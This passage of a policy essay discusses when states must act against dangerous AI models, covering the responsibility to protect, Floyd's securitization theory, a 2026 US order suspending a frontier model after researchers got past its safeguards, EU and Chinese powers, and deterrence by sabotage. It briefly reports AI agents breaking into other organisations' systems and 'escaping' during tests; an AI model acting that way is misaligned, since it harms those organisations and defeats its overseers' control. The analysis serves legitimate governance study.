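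The premise about failing states is a bigger obstacle, because the 2005 commitment is about states that fail to protect people on their own territory. When a plot crosses borders, the country under attack has not necessarily failed its people, and the countries hosting the plotter and the model have mainly failed foreigners. To cover such plots, states would have to accept responsibility for protecting people abroad from threats that start at home. That is a much bigger change than adding a fifth crime to the list, and it would make the commitment more like the rule in *Corfu Channel*.

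### Three test cases

The following invented cases show how far the present commitment reaches:

1. **The cult:** A cult uses a model hosted abroad to prepare a pathogen, which it plans to release in several cities in its own country.
2. **The open release:** A developer is about to publish the weights of a model that gives beginners serious help with biological weapons. Its government has seen the test results and refuses to intervene.
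3. **The persecution:** A government uses AI to pick out members of an ethnic minority from phone records and street cameras, and then imprisons or kills them.

The 2005 commitment already covers the persecution. Imprisoning and killing people because of their ethnicity is a crime against humanity if it is widespread or systematic, and it may be genocide, whether officials choose the victims with a model or a card index. Surveillance alone would not fall under the commitment. The government is committing the crimes itself, so it is manifestly failing to protect its population. Other states have a responsibility to use peaceful means to help protect that population, which could include stopping their own companies from supplying the models.

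The cult's attack would probably be a crime against humanity too. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, such a crime requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that furthers the policy of a state or organisation. In 2010, most of the judges considering violence in Kenya held that the organisation need not resemble a state, though one disagreed.

However, the cult's home state is not manifestly failing if its police are looking for the plotters. In 1995 Japanese police raided the cult Aum Shinrikyo two days after it released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground. They had missed earlier warnings, but Japan had clearly not given up protecting its people. Other states should help such a government, for example by passing on what the developer knows, but they have no grounds for acting against it.

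The responsibility to protect does not fit the open release of an AI model. Publishing a model is not one of the four crimes the doctrine covers, and neither is a government's refusal to stop publication. Someone might later use the model to commit one, but when the government decides, there may be no plotter, no plan and no identifiable population in danger. By the time the government's failure was manifest, thousands of people might have copies of the model.

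Extending the commitment to AI misuse would therefore change little in the persecution case, where it already applies, or in the cult case, where the home state normally does its job. It would matter most in the open release case, but the argument for extending it is weakest there.

### Floyd's theory of mandatory securitization

In *The Duty to Secure* (2024), Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, offers a different basis for duties between states. Her theory is about securitization, which means treating an issue as a threat that calls for emergency measures outside ordinary politics. Most reasonable people would normally find these measures unacceptable, such as mass surveillance or confining people to their homes. The theory covers any sufficiently grave threat, including one that nobody intended, such as a disease or a drought.

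Floyd first asks when emergency measures are permissible. In *The morality of security* (Floyd, Loader and colleagues, 2022), a symposium on her earlier book, she gives five conditions:

1. There is a real threat to the survival or essential character of something.
2. That thing is worth protecting because it meets basic human needs.
3. Those who act sincerely intend to protect it.
4. The expected good is greater than the expected harm.
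5. Emergency measures have a better chance of success than less harmful ones.

The measures become obligatory only after a state has tried less harmful measures and they have failed, a point that Floyd calls "must cause". In *When Is Securitization Morally Required*, Floyd argues that the value of letting people choose among reasonable responses outweighs a mere prediction about which will work best, so a state need not begin with emergency measures even if they seem the best option. Trying milder measures provides better evidence than prediction, and it may also reduce the threat, which matters to a state that could take emergency measures against only five of ten threats.

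The point about evidence is more convincing than the one about choice, because a government's freedom to choose seems unimportant beside thousands of lives. But evidence can take too long to collect. If the police try an ordinary search for the cult and it fails, the pathogen may already be spreading. Floyd allows for this. A government under attack from ballistic missiles does not have to try diplomacy before shooting them down, because it already knows that diplomacy would be too slow. A biological plot in its last days would be a similar exception.

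Floyd gives a state's own people a stronger claim to its protection than outsiders have. *States and the Obligation to Securitize* argues that states exist to provide security, as social-contract philosophers such as Thomas Hobbes thought. A state that fails to provide it loses its justification, so no burden can excuse it from this duty, and it may even conscript people if too few volunteer. If it lacks the means, it must ask for help. Floyd's example is Gabenia, an invented country that needs soldiers to enforce a curfew against dengue fever but has no functioning army.

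The duty to outsiders rests on the equal moral worth of all people, and it has limits. A state must use emergency measures to protect them only if all of the following are true:

1. The ordinary measures that it can itself offer have failed.
2. It has enough capable people who are willing to take the risks.
3. Acting would not make the state or its citizens significantly insecure.
4. The financial burden would not leave the state or its people insecure.

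This difference seems right in general, since people pay taxes and obey laws partly in return for protection. But Floyd overstates it when she claims that failing to act is always worse for a state than acting. A government that doesn't stop an attack on one town has failed badly, yet the state survives. The claim is more plausible for a pandemic or a collapse of the electricity supply.

If the endangered people's own state fails, Floyd ranks the other actors that might help. Those morally to blame for the threat come first, then those that blamelessly caused it or benefited from it, then close security partners, and finally any state able to help. In *Systemic Actors and the Obligation to Securitize*, she gives the UN Security Council the duty to act if these fail or nobody else is responsible. She treats the UN Charter as a social contract between the Council and the people of the world,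 so the Council's duty is as strict as a state's duty to its citizens. The comparison is strained, because the people of the world did not choose the Council and cannot vote it out.

### How Floyd's theory applies to the three cases

The table compares what the two approaches would require of other states.

| Case | Responsibility to protect | Floyd's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cult | Help the home state | Help if the home state asks or is doing nothing; emergency measures only if ordinary help fails |
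| Open release | Nothing specific | Try to stop it by ordinary means, then by emergency measures, but only if the threat is grave and likely enough |
| Persecution | Use peaceful means; be prepared to do more through the Security Council | Act without the government's consent, usually from outside its territory |

In the cult case, the home state should begin with ordinary police work. If that fails, it must use whatever proportionate emergency measures could stop the attack, such as searching buildings without warrants. If the home state asks for help, the country that hosts the developer has a special reason to provide it, because it may have allowed the developer to sell the model without adequate safeguards and has probably collected taxes on the sales. This reason is the argument from harm applied to states, so Floyd would call on the host country before an ally that had nothing to do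 with the threat.

The open release shows the main advantage of Floyd's theory, which is that nobody has to intend the harm. In one of her examples, a rich state dumps toxic waste in a poor one and poisons its water, which leads to a famine. The rich state must deal with the problem and accept a heavier burden than a state that had merely noticed the famine. A government that knowingly permitted a dangerous release would be in much the same position if someone then used the model to cause an epidemic abroad.

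Before the release, though, the threat may not be likely enough to meet Floyd's requirement of "a sufficiently high probability". An added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year justified expensive safeguards under the Learned Hand test, but it is hard to call that a probable threat to anyone's survival. Floyd's theory therefore supports emergency action against a release only when the evidence is much stronger, for example if a known group is waiting to use the model.

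Brown (2025), in *The duty to secure and the Just war*, argues that Floyd's analytical approach to the ethics of war limits how far her ideas apply. For example, Floyd can stipulate who caused the harm in the toxic-waste example and how grave it is, but a government deciding about an openly released model would have to guess.

Law & Liberty's *Security's Mission Creep* quotes Floyd as writing that other states "have a duty to come to the rescue" when a state endangers an innocent minority. The duty holds even if the persecuting government refuses help. But entering its territory would probably start a war and do more harm than good, so Floyd expects outsiders mostly to act from a distance. A country whose companies supply the AI used in the persecution should start by cutting off access, which hardly counts as an emergency measure.

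Floyd and Welsh disagree about whether states must look for threats abroad. Floyd thinks they need not, just as someone who must help a robbery victim they come across needn't patrol the road for victims. Floyd also thinks that looking would make friendly states distrust each other. Welsh thinks states have a duty of conduct that begins with identifying atrocities. Welsh's approach seems better for AI misuse, at least for states that host major developers. Such a state may be the only one able to learn about a plot, and if it had no duty to look, it could avoid its other duties by remaining ignorant.

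### Objections and replies

Powerful states could use any duty to act against AI misuse as a pretext. In 2003 the United States and the United Kingdom invaded Iraq largely because of weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. The 2011 intervention in Libya, which the Security Council had authorised to protect civilians, led some governments to fear that others would misuse the responsibility to protect. A state whose companies sell access to closed AI models would also have a commercial motive to declare a foreign competitor's free model too dangerous to publish.

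Floyd answers that those who act must sincerely intend to protect people. That condition helps us judge a government afterwards, but it will not restrain a dishonest one. Independent evidence would be a stronger restraint. If the developer gave them access, scientists from several countries could test a model before anyone acted against its release. A developer's refusal would not prove that its model was dangerous, just as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors did not prove that it had weapons of mass destruction.

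Another objection is that such duties would erode sovereignty, because nearly every country has AI rules that some other country considers inadequate. Floyd's theory limits these duties. Without a government's consent, other states must act only if the government is itself the threat or if the threat is "unaddressed", meaning that the government has no relevant and targeted strategy against it. Floyd therefore rejects any duty to intervene over gun violence in the United States. American efforts may be poor, but many US states have tightened their gun laws, so the threat is not unaddressed. By the same reasoning, a country with a weak AI law would owe other states an explanation at most.

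The test may protect sovereignty too well, because a government could pass it by announcing a strategy for dangerous models and appointing a committee, while letting every release go ahead. The phrase "manifestly failing" is better because it focuses on whether people are actually protected. A sensible standard for AI would require a government to show that its strategy includes some means of stopping a dangerous release, but not to copy another state's law.

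Critics could also object that extending the responsibility to protect would weaken it where it already applies. The commitment has some force because states agree on its core. The United Nations' *Implementing the responsibility to protect* (2009) says that leaders at the 2005 summit affirmed it unanimously. Welsh reports that the Security Council had referred to it in more than 30 resolutions by autumn 2015. In 2009, then Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon warned that stretching it to cover HIV/AIDS, climate change or natural disasters would undermine that agreement. If it covered AI misuse, a government that feared for its AI industry might oppose the whole commitment, including its protections against genocide.

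This is a strong reason not to add AI misuse to the list of crimes, but states can still act against it. They can apply the existing commitment when someone uses AI to commit one of the four crimes, and negotiate a separate commitment about dangerous releases. The new commitment could be written from the start to address threats to people abroad, unlike the 2005 text.

Finally, emergency powers often outlast the emergency. Fiona de Londras, a legal scholar who contributed to the symposium on Floyd's earlier book, calls the treatment of terrorism since September 2001 "interminable". Governments have built counterterrorism into so many laws and institutions that it no longer looks exceptional. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, kept it for almost two years, and then put several of its powers into ordinary law. The burden of such measures may also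 fall mainly on a minority that has little influence over when they end.

Floyd agrees that this is wrong, and argues in Floyd and colleagues that states must end justified emergency measures once they have neutralised the threat, and unjustified ones immediately. This rule works in the cult case, because the police can arrest the members and destroy the pathogen. It works badly in the open-release case, because people may keep copies of the model for decades, and a government could claim all that time that the threat remained. Emergency powers over AI should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to renew them, and the government should have to show each time that ordinary law is still not enough.

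## What state intervention would involve

A government worried about a model can usually start with measures much milder than emergency powers, such as questioning the developer, testing the model and ordering better safeguards. It can do these things before it considers taking the model off the market. It has less control over a foreign developer, and still less over a foreign government.

### From questions to force

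The table lists the main measures roughly from mildest to most serious, with domestic measures first and cross-border ones second. The evidence column reflects a judgement about how much evidence a government should have, and the law often requires less.

| Measure | Legal basis | Evidence it should need | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding information | EU AI Act; some American state laws require reports | A reason to think the answers bear on safety | Yes, unless secrets leak |
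| Testing the model | EU AI Act; mostly voluntary in the United States | Poor answers, or signs of a dangerous capability | Yes, unless secrets leak |
| Ordering safeguards | EU AI Act | Tests showing a serious risk that existing safeguards don't control | Yes |
| Restricting users | EU AI Act; American export controls, though their reach is disputed | Signs that particular users add to the danger | Yes, but users don't recover their losses |
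| Withdrawing a model | The same | Proof of serious added danger that safeguards can't fix in time | Yes if hosted; with open weights, withdrawal hardly works at all |
| Stopping training | No clear general power in the EU or the United States | Strong signs that nobody could contain the finished model, or that training is itself dangerous | Training can resume, but a lost lead may not return |
| Diplomacy | Open to any state | Enough to justify a private warning | Yes |
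| Export controls | National law | Signs that the goods or access would add to a foreign threat | Yes, but the target may have found another supplier |
| Sanctions | National law; Security Council decisions | Proof that the target is responsible and could change course | Yes, but not the harm to bystanders |
| Sabotage | Usually unlawful; possibly a countermeasure against an earlier breach | Clear proof of the breach, and no milder remedy | Often not |
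| Force | UN Charter: Security Council authorisation, or self-defence against an armed attack | Near certainty of a grave and imminent attack | No |

A government should need more evidence for a measure that would do more damage if the government's suspicion were wrong. It should therefore need more evidence for an air strike, which would kill people, than for a request for documents, which would waste some of the developer's time.

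A state can also have reason to act early when a developer's decision cannot be reversed. Nobody can take back model weights once they are published, so fairly weak evidence can justify ordering a short delay before an open release, even if the same evidence would not justify withdrawing an equally capable hosted model.

Most of the leading developers are American, but Congress has not given any agency a general power to block a dangerous model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to create one. Their draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a new department that could order companies to disconnect or disable dangerous systems, but their bill is still in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban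 powerful AI in the US*. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that legislation will be hard to pass, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

Without such a law, the Trump administration used one designed for exports.

### The order of 12 June 2026

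On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to trusted security partners. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered foreigners in the United States without permanent residence, including Anthropic's own employees. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

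Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the deadline at roughly 90 minutes. Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that his own access ended at 9:59 p.m., which he recorded with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

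The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter cites two legal grounds, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

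A finding by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly triggered the decision. They had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would not confirm this to a House committee. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

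David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. In the summary given by *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said the administration issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks considered the weakness serious enough that Fable 5 could be used as a cyber weapon.

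Anthropic disagreed with almost all of this. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, it made four main objections:

1. The government had given it only verbal evidence.
2. The flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too.
3. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once.
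4. Perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so the same standard would stop nearly every developer from releasing new models.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in a statute. It later tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit code. The company ran these tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

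On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed offline while Anthropic trained a new filter against the reported technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

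Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing for joint research. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. He said in a statement that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Yet an executive order Trump signed on 2 June expressly rejected any mandatory licensing of AI models.

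The government has published neither its technical evaluation nor an explanation of why similar models stayed on sale. Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused an earlier request remains unresolved. Lutnick's letter of 30 June mentions three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on release standards, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane points out that their specific terms are secret. The letter also reserves the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but it does not define either condition more precisely or give Anthropic a right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

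### Whether the order was justified

An emergency order can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small, because officials have to act on what they know at the time. But it should also be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would have worked. If Sacks is right, the government tried a request first, which counts in its favour. It could still have suspended only Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave Mythos 5's vetted users nothing they didn't already have.

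The order was also poorly targeted. It was written to keep out foreigners, but Americans can attack hospitals too. It stopped American attackers only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from anyone else. The problem was a gap in a filter, which a better filter eventually fixed. An agency with the legal power to order safeguards could have demanded that filter at the start. The lack of such a power partly excuses the officials, but the order was still flawed.

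Whether the order was proportionate depends on how much danger it removed. If eight other models could produce the same code, Fable 5 gave attackers no extra help in producing it, and switching it off prevented almost nothing. But its users, including people who protect computer systems, lost the model for 18 days. A suspension of two or three days while CAISI checked Amazon's report would have been much easier to defend.

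Governments also have no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June finding would score very low on added capability. The companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so a public body should set the final version.

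The government could have kept the technical details secret and still told Anthropic in writing what danger it saw. Since it gave no reasons, it is hard to rule out that officials were punishing a company they disliked. Defense Secretary Hegseth, whose department was in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. In that legal fight, Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was unlawful, and wrote that an "empty invocation of national security" does not entitle the government to retaliate (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). There is no comparable finding about the export order. According to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This suggests that it was worried about more than one company, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

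The order was also subject to little review. Kessler confirmed that the letter had not gone through the review by other departments that licence applications normally receive. The Export Control Reform Act, on which the order relied, exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from much of the usual judicial review. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, nevertheless sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web (2026)). Now that the controls have been lifted, the court may never have to decide whether they were legal.

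The main legal difficulty is that using a hosted model may not be an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export. But a person who asks Fable 5 a question never receives its weights or code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to call the answer a release of the model. The department could reply that a rival with enough of Fable's answers can train its own model on them. The essay responds that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the program as a release of the source code. Rozenshtein thinks the department's authority is at least plausible, but he notes that the House passed a bill in January to cover remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not.

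On the public evidence, the order was neither necessary nor proportionate. Secret evidence could change that conclusion, but it could not excuse the failure to give reasons or provide a proper review. The episode may also have made it harder for developers to opt out of the voluntary system. The order of 2 June invites them to show the government their models up to 30 days before release, and Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit their models if they decline.

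### European powers and Chinese plans

The European Commission has the milder powers that the American government lacked. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can first demand information, then evaluate the model itself if the information is inadequate, and then require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict access to a model, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases it could withdraw or even recall a model, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

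These powers come with safeguards for the developer. The Commission must state its grounds and give the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts. If the AI Office had received Amazon's report, it would probably have begun by asking Anthropic for its test results. This process is fairer than the American order, but it could be too slow if someone were already using a serious jailbreak to plot an attack.

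So far the Commission has used only the mildest of its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests for information to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

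The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the companies had volunteered documents but the Office found them insufficient. The incidents were accidents rather than misuse, but they will help show how far the EU's powers reach. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, since it contains exemptions for research. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

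A European recall would also be narrower than the American order was, because it would apply only to the EU market. A plotter in Brazil could keep using the model. The United States can stop an American developer from serving anyone, so it has more power than any other state to prevent misuse of that developer's models, and correspondingly more responsibility to do so.

China has approached the problem through disaster planning. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe how its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September apply the four phases of China's emergency law to generative AI:

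1. **Prevention and preparedness:** providers plan and invest before anything goes wrong.
2. **Monitoring and early warning:** they watch what goes into and comes out of their models, preferably with automated tools.
3. **Response and rescue:** they act quickly to contain an incident, which the guidelines grade at one of four levels of severity.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction:** they repair the damage and assess how well they responded.

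The guidelines are not binding, and there is no publicly known case of China using them in an AI emergency. However, a 2023 Chinese regulation requires many public AI services to register and pass a security assessment before release, so in one respect China intervenes earlier than the United States or the EU. The assessments mainly cover content, including whether a model upholds "core socialist values", not whether it could help someone make a weapon, so a dangerous model could still pass. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers decide in advance what they will do if a model crosses a threshold.

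The Chinese plan covers what to do once the harm has begun, which Europe largely leaves to other laws. Recalling a model does not treat people who are already infected, so a good system would combine Europe's graduated powers over developers with rehearsed plans for hospitals, power companies and the police.

### Acting against another state

The most ambitious case for preventive action abroad predates modern AI. In *A Duty to Prevent* (2004), published soon after the invasion of Iraq, Lee Feinstein, a former State Department official, and Anne-Marie Slaughter, an international lawyer, proposed a counterpart to the responsibility to protect for weapons of mass destruction. Their argument is roughly as follows:

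1. Weapons of mass destruction are most dangerous in the hands of rulers whom nobody at home can restrain.
2. Rules that treat all governments alike are often too slow to stop such rulers.
3. So other states have a duty to act early, and together, to prevent these rulers from acquiring or using the weapons.

Feinstein and Slaughter prefer diplomacy, inspections and sanctions, with force as a last resort. They argue that states should go to the Security Council first and then to a regional organisation. A smaller coalition or a single state may act only if good-faith attempts through both have failed.

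The strongest criticism of judging the threat by a ruler's character is that character is poor evidence of what weapons he has. Saddam Hussein fitted the profile of a dangerous ruler almost perfectly. He faced no restraint at home and had used chemical weapons before, yet the stockpiles used to justify the invasion did not exist. A copied AI model would be even harder to find, since its weights can fit on a portable drive. The focus on rulers also suits AI badly because much of the most capable AI comes from democracies, and a cult can download a model from an open society as easily as from a closed one. The preference for early, collective and peaceful action is still sensible, but states should apply it to dangerous models wherever they come from.

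In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on fear rather than duty to restrain states. They argue that if one state came close to building AI far more capable than people, its rivals would fear domination or disaster and sabotage the project first. Because every state knows this, none should dare to race ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The threatened measures range from spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical attacks on data centres. To keep the threats from starting a war, they suggest building data centres away from cities and making the order of escalation clear.

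This theory is about states racing for dominance. Deterrence would do little against a cult, which has no data centre to lose, and the three authors instead recommend keeping chips and model weights secure from terrorists. Even between states, it is unclear what would trigger an attack, because no event as visible as a missile launch shows that an AI project has become intolerable. A government might bomb a data centre because of a false rumour, or wait until the dangerous model had already been copied. The target might also have nuclear weapons. Defenders can reply that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whatever anyone recommends, so it is better to make the threats predictable. That may be true, but it is a reason to reduce the temptation rather than to treat sabotage as a duty. Bombing a data centre before any attack has occurred would also normally violate the UN Charter.

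A verified agreement could reduce the temptation by letting states check on each other. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains how inspectors might enforce limits on large training runs. Advanced chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of the training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of it to check that the snapshots matched. Governments would also track sales of these chips so that nobody could secretly assemble a large data centre. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposed an agreement led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs.

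The strongest criticism of such an agreement is that much dangerous misuse does not involve training a model. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so inspectors looking for huge training runs would not notice a plotter using a model he had already downloaded. As methods improve, developers can also train an equally capable model with less computing, so states would have to keep lowering the limit. States also cheat on agreements. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Inspections would make cheating harder but would also expose commercial and military secrets.

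An agreement between states would work best against models that don't exist yet, and it could require governments to test those models before anyone published them. It is more promising than the other two proposals because it would give states shared evidence before anyone had to consider force. But it would take years to negotiate, so governments need national powers in the meantime.

### When the developer or the state fails

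The developer should normally act first, because it knows its model best and can repair a filter faster than the state can order the repair. One failed safeguard does not oblige the state to take over, since no developer can make a filter perfect. Due diligence requires the state to step in when the danger is grave and the developer cannot or will not control it. Floyd's rule that a state should normally try milder measures before stronger ones, and move on only if they fail, is a good guide to how it should begin.

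Suppose CAISI found that a hosted model gave beginners serious help with a pathogen. If the developer restricted the capability within days and the new safeguards passed an independent test, the state would mainly have to keep checking that they worked. If the developer disputed the finding and left the model online, the state should order safeguards, and suspend the model if the developer ignored the order or could not comply in time. It should act sooner if the developer intended to publish the weights.

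Sometimes the state has to act even when the developer has done nothing wrong. A company can't be expected to arrest a plotter or vaccinate a city, or to protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service without help. The state also has to set common rules when competition keeps developers from adopting an expensive safeguard on their own.

If the state does nothing, the developer still has the duties that follow from the argument from harm. The absence of an order is not evidence that a model is safe, and officials may know less about the model than the developer does. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, has said that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market (AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The developer in the example should therefore restrict the capability and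 keep the weights closed without waiting for instructions.

A developer whose government ignores a warning should also look for others who will act. If the warning is about a planned attack abroad, the developer should tell the country at risk. If it is about a dangerous capability, the developer can give the evidence to legislators, foreign testing institutes and other developers, and publish as much as it safely can. This may annoy officials who buy its products or control its exports, but that burden is small compared with mass death.

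The government's inaction does not give the developer the government's powers. The developer may close accounts and refuse customers, but it may not break into a plotter's computer or sabotage a rival's model. Private companies would be even worse than states at deciding when sabotage is justified, because they profit from their rivals' failures and nobody has authorised them to use force.

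## Whether humanitarian duty explains which threats states respond to

A developer that warns foreign governments needs to know which of them are likely to act. All of them may have a duty to act, but governments have ignored far deadlier threats than any AI model has posed so far. Most of the evidence about what makes governments act comes from wars and massacres, though a few AI cases from 2026 allow a rough comparison.

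### Having a duty and acting on it

States may have a duty to protect people from mass killing even if that duty doesn't explain why they protect people. The claim that they have this duty is moral, so no record of inaction could refute it, just as a high burglary rate doesn't show that burglary is permissible. The claim that they act because of the duty is about causes, and it could be false even if every state accepted the duty.

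A norm can be valid even if states often break it. According to *Implementation in practice*, protecting civilians has become a norm of UN peacekeeping since the failures of the early 1990s. Yet a 2014 UN report found that states that supplied troops routinely avoided using force to protect civilians, even though mandates often allowed it.

States can also do what duty requires for other reasons. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia in 1978 and 1979 removed the Khmer Rouge, who had killed well over a million people, but Vietnam invaded mainly because Cambodian forces kept attacking its border. Many governments condemned the invasion, and the Khmer Rouge kept Cambodia's seat at the UN. To find out whether duty motivates states, we need cases in which duty would lead them to act differently than their other motives would.

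### Three explanations and what they predict

If states respond to threats out of humanitarian duty, their response should grow with the number of lives at risk, regardless of where the victims live. States should also sometimes act even when doing so seriously harms their own interests.

If self-interest drives states, they are likely to respond to threats to their own territory, economy or position against rivals. They might still help strangers, but mostly when helping requires little of them. A massacre that sends a million refugees across a border would probably get more attention from neighbouring states than an equally deadly one that doesn't.

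The third possibility is that states respond to public attention. If so, we would expect them to act after the public has seen identifiable victims, whether there are eight or 80,000. There is good evidence that individuals behave this way. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave about twice as much when an appeal named and pictured a hungry seven-year-old girl as when it gave statistics about millions of people.

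These predictions overlap, which makes them hard to test. Gilligan and Stedman, in *Where Do the Peacekeepers Go?* (2003), point out that wars that kill many people also tend to be large, and large wars worry strategists even if they don't care about the victims. They think location separates the explanations better, because a humanitarian should not care where a war happens. But even a bias towards Europe could arise either because Western governments have more at stake there or because Western journalists report more from there.

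Many earlier studies looked only at places where the UN had intervened, searching for features they had in common. This cannot show why the UN intervened, because wars in which it did not intervene may have had the same features.

### Where the UN intervenes

Gilligan and Stedman avoided this by studying all 60 civil wars that began or continued after 1988, 19 of which received UN missions. They estimated how quickly the UN intervened using survival analysis, a method medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. The method can include wars that ended before any mission arrived, and it treats a mission in the first year as a stronger response than one in the tenth.

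Deaths were the most robust predictor of whether a war received a mission. The paper estimates that an average war in Africa that had gone ten years without a mission had about a 1% chance of receiving one that year, and that the chance would have been almost 50% if the war had killed 630,000 more people. The coefficients in the paper's table imply a much smaller rise, to about 3%. By either estimate, more deaths made a mission more likely, as we would expect if humanitarian duty explained states' responses.

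The size of the government's army had an even larger effect. The table implies that the UN would intervene at about 23 times the rate if the army had 100,000 soldiers instead of 246,000. Strong governments can refuse a mission, and few countries want to send troops against them. The UN is much less likely to help people whose government is strong enough to resist. This pattern fits an explanation based on states' interests better than one based on humanitarian duty.

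Location also affected how quickly the UN intervened. It took 13 years to intervene in Cambodia. According to the model, it would have intervened in an identical war in Africa after about ten months, in Europe after four months and in Latin America after three. The figure for Asia calls for caution, because Cambodia was the only Asian war in the sample that received a mission. The difference in speed also may not reflect prejudice, since Asian governments may have been less willing to let the UN in.

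The UN was no more likely to intervene in countries that exported a lot of raw materials, or in former colonies of the Security Council's five permanent members, which counts against some cruder theories about self-interest.

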